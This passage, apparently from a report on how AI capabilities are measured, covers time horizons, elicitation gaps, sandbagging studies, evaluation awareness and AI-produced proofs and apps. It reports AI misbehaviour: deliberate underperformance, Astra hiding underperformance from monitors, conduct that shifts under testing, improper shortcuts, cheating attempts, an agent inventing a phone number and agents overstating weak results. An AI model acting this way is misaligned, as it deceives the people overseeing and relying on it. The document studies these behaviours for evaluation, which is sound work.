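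Leaving out the cheating attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of judging a model only on outputs that were attempts at the task. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than a year of continuous work. METR therefore used OpenAI's other benchmark results and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

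### Horizons on judgement and real research

In November 2026 METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

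These results fit the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Automatic benchmarks tend to use the same kinds of tasks, so they are likely to show the fastest progress where training is easiest. Still, METR's own staff are a small group with particular standards, and a model whose designs they reject might be useful to other researchers.

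In September 2026 the writer Ramez Naam read an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes from OpenAI's chart of how its models performed on the company's own research tasks. This is about one-twelfth of Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks. In November he added, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's results would predict. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks avoid because they need tasks with a clear right answer.

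Messiness is a plausible explanation, but the comparison can't isolate it. The two figures concern different companies' models, and the people who estimated task lengths may have used different standards. An OpenAI researcher who knows the project well will finish a task sooner than METR's newcomers would, so the same task would count as shorter. Growth could also look slow because staff give the models harder tasks of the same length as the models improve, which would make success rates rise less than ability does. The two figures are therefore a good reason not to apply METR's horizons directly to research work, but they don't provide a conversion rate.

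### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Most benchmarks test tasks separately, while a real operation can fail at any point. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a network. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step, one try per step and independent results would complete the whole attack in about 19% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would do so in about 52%. High scores on isolated cyber tasks can therefore overstate how often a model would complete a whole attack. They can also understate it, since a model that keeps its progress can retry a failed step.

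The exercise measures how many attacks a model completes and how many steps it reaches. The step count helps distinguish between models that never finish, since stopping at the third step and stopping at the thirty-first would otherwise both count simply as failure. But the count is rough, because one hard step may be stronger evidence of capability than ten easy ones.

The two Astra models consistently completed the harder Zero Energy range only eight months after Claude Mythos Preview first completed this chain. These completions are stronger evidence of how the models would perform in an attack on a similar network than answers to any set of separate questions, because the models had to choose their next steps and use what they had found earlier.

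Neither range had active defenders, as AISI acknowledged, so a model could be noticed without consequence and keep trying until something worked. If each of 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of alerting a security team, about 81% of otherwise successful attacks would cause at least one alert. How many of those attacks the team would stop depends on how quickly it responds and whether the model can avoid detection when detection has consequences, neither of which AISI's exercises measured.

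## How testing effort and deliberate underperformance change a result

GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the same benchmark on the day OpenAI launched it in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Someone who saw only the lower score would have badly underestimated what Astra could do on those tasks.

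Evaluators call the work of getting a system's best performance out of it elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measured and what better elicitation would have shown:

gap = (highest s(e) for any e in E) − s(e₀)

Here s(e) is the system's score when someone uses the methods e, e₀ is the methods the tester used, and E contains every method that the relevant users could try. E is larger for a government than for a hobbyist, so the same test result can have a small gap for the hobbyist and a large one for the government. Since nobody can try everything in E, a measured gap is normally a lower bound. Astra is unusual because a score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement, so the gap for the lower score is just over 37 points.

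### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it is not the percentage of games solved.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward through a game. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

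| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the harness changed the score by at least 35 points at every level. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

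OpenAI had found the likely reason in July, when its older model GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

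The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what a customer could get from Astra, since OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in promoting the higher score, but it is right that a test of operational capability should include the features people will use. Neither score is good evidence of how well a model would do office work or research. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

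On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, an eightfold difference. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

### Where the gap comes from

The simplest cause of a misleadingly low score is the prompt. A model may give up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format, and a user who notices can often fix either problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practices among AI developers, recommends asking for the same knowledge in several wordings and checking whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

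Tools can change how a model approaches a task. In a separate run on ARC-AGI-3, Astra could write and run code in a sandbox. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter. Joint performance is the right measure for an operational claim, provided real users will have the same tools.

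Changing the harness can affect a score more than moving to the next generation of a model. In 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part, a gap ten times as large as the one between the two models. Anthropic gave its models only one attempt at such tasks, which may explain some of its lower score. In 2026, according to TNW, a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level.

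Spending more on each attempt often improves the result, but cost is a poor measure of effort. On the standard harness, Astra's best run was also its cheapest, at about $26,000 compared with $37,000 to $50,000 for the others. The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost even less, between $17,000 and $24,000. A model that reasons more may understand a game sooner and waste fewer actions. Outside testers also cannot reproduce some results. TNW reports that OpenAI revised GPT-5.6 Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level the company does not sell.

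The number of attempts allowed can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is appropriate for a user who can tell which of several results is best, for example by measuring which program runs fastest, but it is misleading for one who has to accept the first answer.

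Further training is the most powerful of these methods but the least widely available. It changes the model's weights, so testers need either the developer's cooperation or a model that anyone can download.

Testing effort can also make a score too high. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good configurations and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

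### Experiments with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a tester has failed to find. Researchers get round this by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can measure its full ability with the password, then see how much of it a tester can recover without it:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

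*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models. The researchers added circuit-breaking to some of them, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing and makes the ability harder to recover. The methods were prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it runs.

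On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommended fine-tuning whenever an evaluator can do it.

Later work has complicated this advice. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that steering could work after all. ("Sandbagging" is the field's word for deliberate underperformance.) Their method compares a model's internal activity when it answers properly with its activity when it underperforms, and finds a direction, v, that separates the two. It then replaces the activity h with

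h − (h·v)v + t*v

where h·v is how far the activity currently lies along that direction and t* is how far it lies when the model answers properly. Ordinary steering pushes the activity by some amount, whereas this sets it to a particular value. Across eleven password-locked models, it recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability. On three of the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

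In one small model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy hardly rose until the value had moved about 60% of the way to its target, then rose steeply. A tester who moved it only halfway would have seen almost no improvement and might have concluded that there was no further capability to find. Scores that stay flat as testers try harder are therefore weak evidence that a model has reached its limit.

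The method recovered nothing useful from a circuit-broken model. It also needs at least a few examples of the model performing properly, which an evaluator who doesn't know whether the model is deliberately underperforming may not have. A direction found for models prompted to underperform did not work on models trained to underperform, so the evaluator also needs some idea of what causes the underperformance.

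*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) casts doubt on fine-tuning as the default method. It tested several methods on four locked versions of Mistral, an open-weight model. Two started from the base model and two from a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions each locked version answered correctly.

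| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| The paper's own change to the weights | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

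No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who used only worked examples would have missed more than half of what the circuit-broken base model could do, and one who used only fine-tuning would have missed much of what the password-locked models could do. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between repeated trials, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points. Researchers proposing a rival method have little reason to perfect the alternatives, so fine-tuning may do better if other researchers applied it. The safest policy is to try several methods and take the highest score.

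### Finding the ability without detecting the deception

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI in which the testers, unlike the researchers in the experiments above, did not know which models were hiding abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

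Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were deliberately underperforming. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored both underperforming models to full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. Someone who only wants to know what a model can do can often use the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. The cause matters more when deciding whether to trust the model.

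The demonstration had to come from the test on which the model was underperforming, because training on other tests did not help. An evaluator therefore needs at least one correct answer to that kind of problem, which may be impossible to get if the problem is beyond human experts. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform without having been deliberately trained to. Their ten models, including five from a trial round, were too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

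### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is now common, although developers measure it in different ways. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and counted cases in which a model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. The rate was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort.

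None of these figures measures how often models deliberately fail capability tests. cheema complains that Anthropic's latest card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic said the effects appeared modest for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

The effects on conduct can be large and can go in either direction. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt to tell Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took an improper shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%.

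Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in real use. The six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 23% of real ones. Models that correctly guessed the purpose of the test succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but the result suggests that a model can do badly because it has misread what the tester wants, without intending to hide anything.

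For capability, recognition casts more doubt on failures than on successes. A model cannot pretend to solve a problem it is unable to solve, unless it finds a way to cheat, but it can fail one that it could have solved. Suppose a capable model would succeed in a fraction p of honest attempts, and there is a probability d that it underperforms throughout the test. The probability that it fails all n attempts is

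d + (1 − d)(1 − p)^n

If p is 10% and d is zero, a capable model has only about a 0.18% chance of failing 60 times in a row. A model that lacks the ability would certainly fail every time, so the 60 failures are about 560 times more probable if the model is incapable. If d is 10%, they are only about ten times more probable. More attempts hardly help, because this ratio can never exceed 1/d, which further limits what the zero-success bound can prove.

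A success loses much less of its value as evidence than a failure does. Suppose an incapable model has a 1% chance of passing at least once, through luck or a faulty test. A capable model is then about 100 times as likely to pass as an incapable one if d is zero, and about 90 times as likely if d is 10%.

Nobody has a good estimate of d for current models. It could be far below the rate of evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best. Reading a model's written reasoning used to offer some reassurance, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, when testers told it to, Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing. This shows that Astra can hide underperformance, though not that it tends to, so clean-looking reasoning is no longer a strong argument for a very low d.

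### Whether enough effort can set an upper bound

Evaluators disagree about whether a thorough but unsuccessful effort is evidence of the most a system could do. Sceptics such as Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers cannot tell whether they have seen a system's best performance. Effort also has no accepted unit. A developer can report the hours and money it spent, but no established rule converts them into a margin of safety. After release, many more people can find what a few evaluators missed in a few weeks. In 2024, users were still finding ways round the safety training of nearly every new model within hours or days, although the developers had searched for such weaknesses before release.

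The reply is that an evaluator can replace the real user with a tester who is at least as dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart partly concede this for misuse by people. If a hundred skilled full-time contractors cannot get a model to help with an attack, a lone amateur probably can't either. The upper limit then depends on how the testers' skill, time, money and access compare with those of real users, which an evaluator can at least attempt to judge. For a model that might deliberately underperform, the evaluator instead trains a copy to do the dangerous task as well as possible and uses the copy's score as the limit.

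This reply is sound, but it gives only an upper bound for a stated group of users over a stated period. It also assumes that the test task is at least as easy as the real one, or similar enough for the result to carry over, and that the testers are at least as able as the users they represent.

Testing a trained copy in place of the model adds three further conditions. First, the training tasks must include some on which the model would underperform. If an evaluator trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, chosen at random, and tests on the rest, a task on which the model underperforms has an even chance of being left out of training. Second, the people who write the demonstrations or grade the results must be able to recognise the best performance, and they may fail to when the model's most effective strategy is one that no human would use. Third, the training must work with the few examples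 available. The evidence on this is mixed, since the single demonstration in the AISI contest is encouraging but fine-tuning gave erratic results on Mistral.

Tests on password-locked models can give these assumptions only limited support, because they show whether a method recovers a known ability, not whether it would find an unknown one. Underperformance with a natural cause might also respond differently from an artificial lock. Le and colleagues made some progress here by using reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer wrongly whenever a prompt looked like an evaluation, though this behaviour was still created on purpose. The model got 85% right without such a cue and 4% with one, and their method recovered 99% of the difference.

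The bound also holds only as long as the conditions behind it do. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better harness or training method, and can restrict access if the result is worse. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools and share the improved version. Evaluators would then have to anticipate everything the research community might try, including methods that don't exist yet, and no red team can do that. A later test might show that the model had become dangerous, but the developer could not recall the copies.

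## Finished products and long tasks in the real world

AI systems have produced proofs of open mathematical conjectures, a working compiler and an app that Apple accepted into its App Store. Finished products like these have some advantages over test scores as evidence of capability. Anyone can inspect or use them, and a system that deliberately underperformed would not have finished them. But a product does not reveal how its makers made it.

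A sound product establishes that the people and software behind it succeeded at least once. An observer who wants to conclude more than that about the AI system needs the answers to four questions:

- How many attempts did the system make, including any that nobody announced?
- What did people contribute, both during the work and through earlier research?
- What did all the attempts cost?
- Who checked the result, and what did the check cover?

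In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list similar complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a 2026 lecture on AI mathematics. He objected that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the extent of human help. He also pointed out that part of a solution may already exist in the literature.

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as a selection. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that an OpenAI researcher acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but that the company did not disclose how many, so outsiders could not calculate a success rate. Ten successes would be a rate of 50% if the system made 20 attempts and 0.1% if it made 10,000.

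### A fixed set of open problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. For Epoch AI, he chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. Epoch gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture, without human guidance and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

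Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results of every attempt by five models on 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra initially resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra resolved three more when Epoch made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
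| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or $330 each. All attempts together cost over $220,000, so roughly 98% of the money went to attempts that produced no solution. Someone who saw only the successes would have badly underestimated the cost of finding a solution.

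The 3% score is also a poor guide to Astra's chances on any particular problem. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. It made 172 attempts in total on 56 other problems and solved none of them. Another attempt at one of those 56 therefore probably has much less than a 3% chance of success.

Epoch's budget limit allowed Astra to spend nearly twice the intended amount, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the harness used those of an older model. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by not counting a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Their figure of roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run matches the intended limit, but the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, so the run cost closer to $37,000.

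The requirement to use Lean may make the scores too low. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before formalising it.

Epoch AI's web page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the set, counted 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release. Astra's failures in Epoch's tests were therefore weak evidence of what a different model or a larger effort could achieve two months later.

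### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October 2026, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each family answered one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. The real rate would be higher if the model also solved problems OpenAI thought too minor to publish, and lower if some manuscripts are wrong or only partly answer their problems.

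OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried but did not publish the ones the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem are hard for the model. OpenAI said that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, but this figure appears to leave out the failures.

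About 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof, and the others depend on human readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

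The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the others closely in a day. Outside review since then has been patchy. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

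In late November Infobae still counted only three withdrawals. The low count is mildly reassuring, but a manuscript may also go unchallenged because few people can follow it. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

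If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone trusts the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the question people wanted answered, as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, and judge whether the answer matters.

The Lean code and the written paper can also differ. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published a Lean proof with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the claim that the model solved the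 problem but does not show that the paper's argument is correct.

Outsiders have even less evidence to judge a claim OpenAI made on 26 October about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory has sound mathematical foundations, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is mainly evidence of what OpenAI believes.

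Expert review of proofs without Lean is slow and expensive. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. In February 2026 OpenAI tried all ten problems of the first round. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five of OpenAI's proofs were probably correct, but that experts rejected one that the company had been confident in. In the second round the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. According to Scientific American, the organisers paid the graders and brought them together for two days to speed up a process that typically takes half a year or more.

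### What people had already done

An AI system's solution can be correct even when much of its content came from people. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed. This was useful evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but not that it could prove new theorems.

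Most cases are less clear. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026 used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so the results still have value, but they are weaker evidence that the model could solve a problem on which nobody had made recent progress.

The same difficulty arose in biology in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover an enzyme system. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the result may show that Claude can develop a research group's findings, but it doesn't show that Claude could have made the discovery without them. A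 dated record of what the group told Claude, and of what Claude had produced before then, would help settle how much each contributed.

People also contribute by supervising. A single engineer supervised the use of AI to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. This is good evidence that one skilled engineer can direct AI through a very large software project, but much weaker evidence of what the AI would do under a less skilled engineer or without supervision. A translation is also easier to specify and check than a new product, because the old program shows how the new one should behave.

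### Open-world evaluation

Researchers can design a real project so that they know the answers to the four questions in advance. Kapoor and colleagues call this open-world evaluation and describe it using five dimensions. The work takes place among live users, services or platforms. It would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another. The researchers study one task or a few, and they may step in when an agent runs into an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing. They judge the result mainly by reading detailed logs of what the agent did.

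No single dimension decides whether a project qualifies. Kapoor and colleagues include Anthropic's C compiler, which a team of Claude agents wrote for about $20,000, even though the agents worked in a sandbox. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics found the compiler well below what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Both reactions are reasonable, because the project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time but weaker evidence that the result is good enough for professional use.

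For their own first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and an open harness called OpenClaw. The app, for breathing exercises, was easy to write. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review process required to publish it.

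The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25, and almost all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent found a way of checking that cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The researchers had also spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the computer and accounts, which they would not need to do again for a second app.

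People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or a software crash. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth against the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details. More worryingly, the logs show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Apple's approval was therefore a weak check on both the product and how the agent made it.

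The experiment had good records but only one full attempt, which succeeded. At 95% confidence, that result rules out only success rates below 5%. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment gave no evidence of how the agent would respond to a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues list seven limits of the method. Other researchers may be unable to reproduce a run. Results can vary more between runs than between agents, so the method is poor at ranking agents, and a success under favourable conditions is a poor guide to a typical attempt. Experts need a lot of time to judge the work. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so a reader may miss important behaviour. Each human intervention makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. Finally, the internet keeps changing, so an agent may find a ready-made answer there, and a task repeated a year later is a different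 test.

### Complete papers that experts rejected

Judging whether research is good is harder than deciding whether to accept an app, as Apple did. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judged them without knowing who wrote them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues object in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten such papers has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

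Kirgis and colleagues instead took the research questions from two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent, and asked researchers who had worked on the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful chips. They could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

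The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the faults were errors of judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have fixed the papers.

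The study covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced similar faults, so the first harness is less likely to have caused them. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Asking experts which part of a long task an agent will fail at is evidently not a safe substitute for running the task.

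### Possibility, reliability and cost per success

A sound finished product is strong evidence that an AI system can do the task, provided people did not supply the crucial part. It is weak evidence that the system is reliable, because one that usually fails can still succeed if it makes enough attempts. If the developer shows only the success, an observer can hardly distinguish such a system from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

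Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success in relation to cost. The simplest such measure is

cost per success = total cost of all attempts and checks / number of sound results

Suppose two developers each spend $5,000 running an agent on the same task, and each publishes one excellent result.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1,000 | $100 |
| Attempts | 5 | 50 |
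| Sound results | 4 | 1 |
| Cost per success | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| Cost per success if an expert checks every attempt for $200 | $1,500 | $15,000 |

Agent B appears to cost a tenth as much as agent A if we count only its successful attempt. Once we include failed attempts, it costs four times as much, or ten times as much if an expert has to find the one good result among 50.

In its benchmark run on the Erdős problems, Astra made 68 attempts at $300 each and produced two solutions, which comes to about $10,200 per success. Checking the solutions adds little to the cost because a computer does it. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only two successes. If the 68 problems were a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10% for the success rate, and from about $2,900 to $84,000 for the cost per success. Across all of Epoch's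 attempts, the cost was over $44,000 per problem solved, partly because Epoch kept paying for attempts at problems that Astra never solved.

Cost per success corrects for hidden failures, but it counts only the money spent on them, not the damage they do. That is enough for proofs, because Lean rejects the failed ones. But when an agent sends payments or changes a live database, one bad attempt could cost more than all the successful ones are worth. For such tasks, a user also needs to know how often the agent fails and how much damage each failure does.

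## Trials with human users and records of everyday use

People who use an AI system usually decide which tasks to give it, correct its work and judge whether the result is good enough. Their employer decides which tools they may use and who checks the output. A strong model can therefore achieve less in practice than a weaker one whose users know what to ask of it. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the difference between what people achieve with a system and what they would have achieved without it.

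### What random assignment adds

Let Y₁ be a person's result with AI and Y₀ the same person's result without it. The uplift is the average of Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody can observe both results for the same person doing the same task at the same time. Ordinary records allow only a comparison between users and non-users, which mixes two things:

users' average − non-users' average = uplift among users + the gap there would have been without AI

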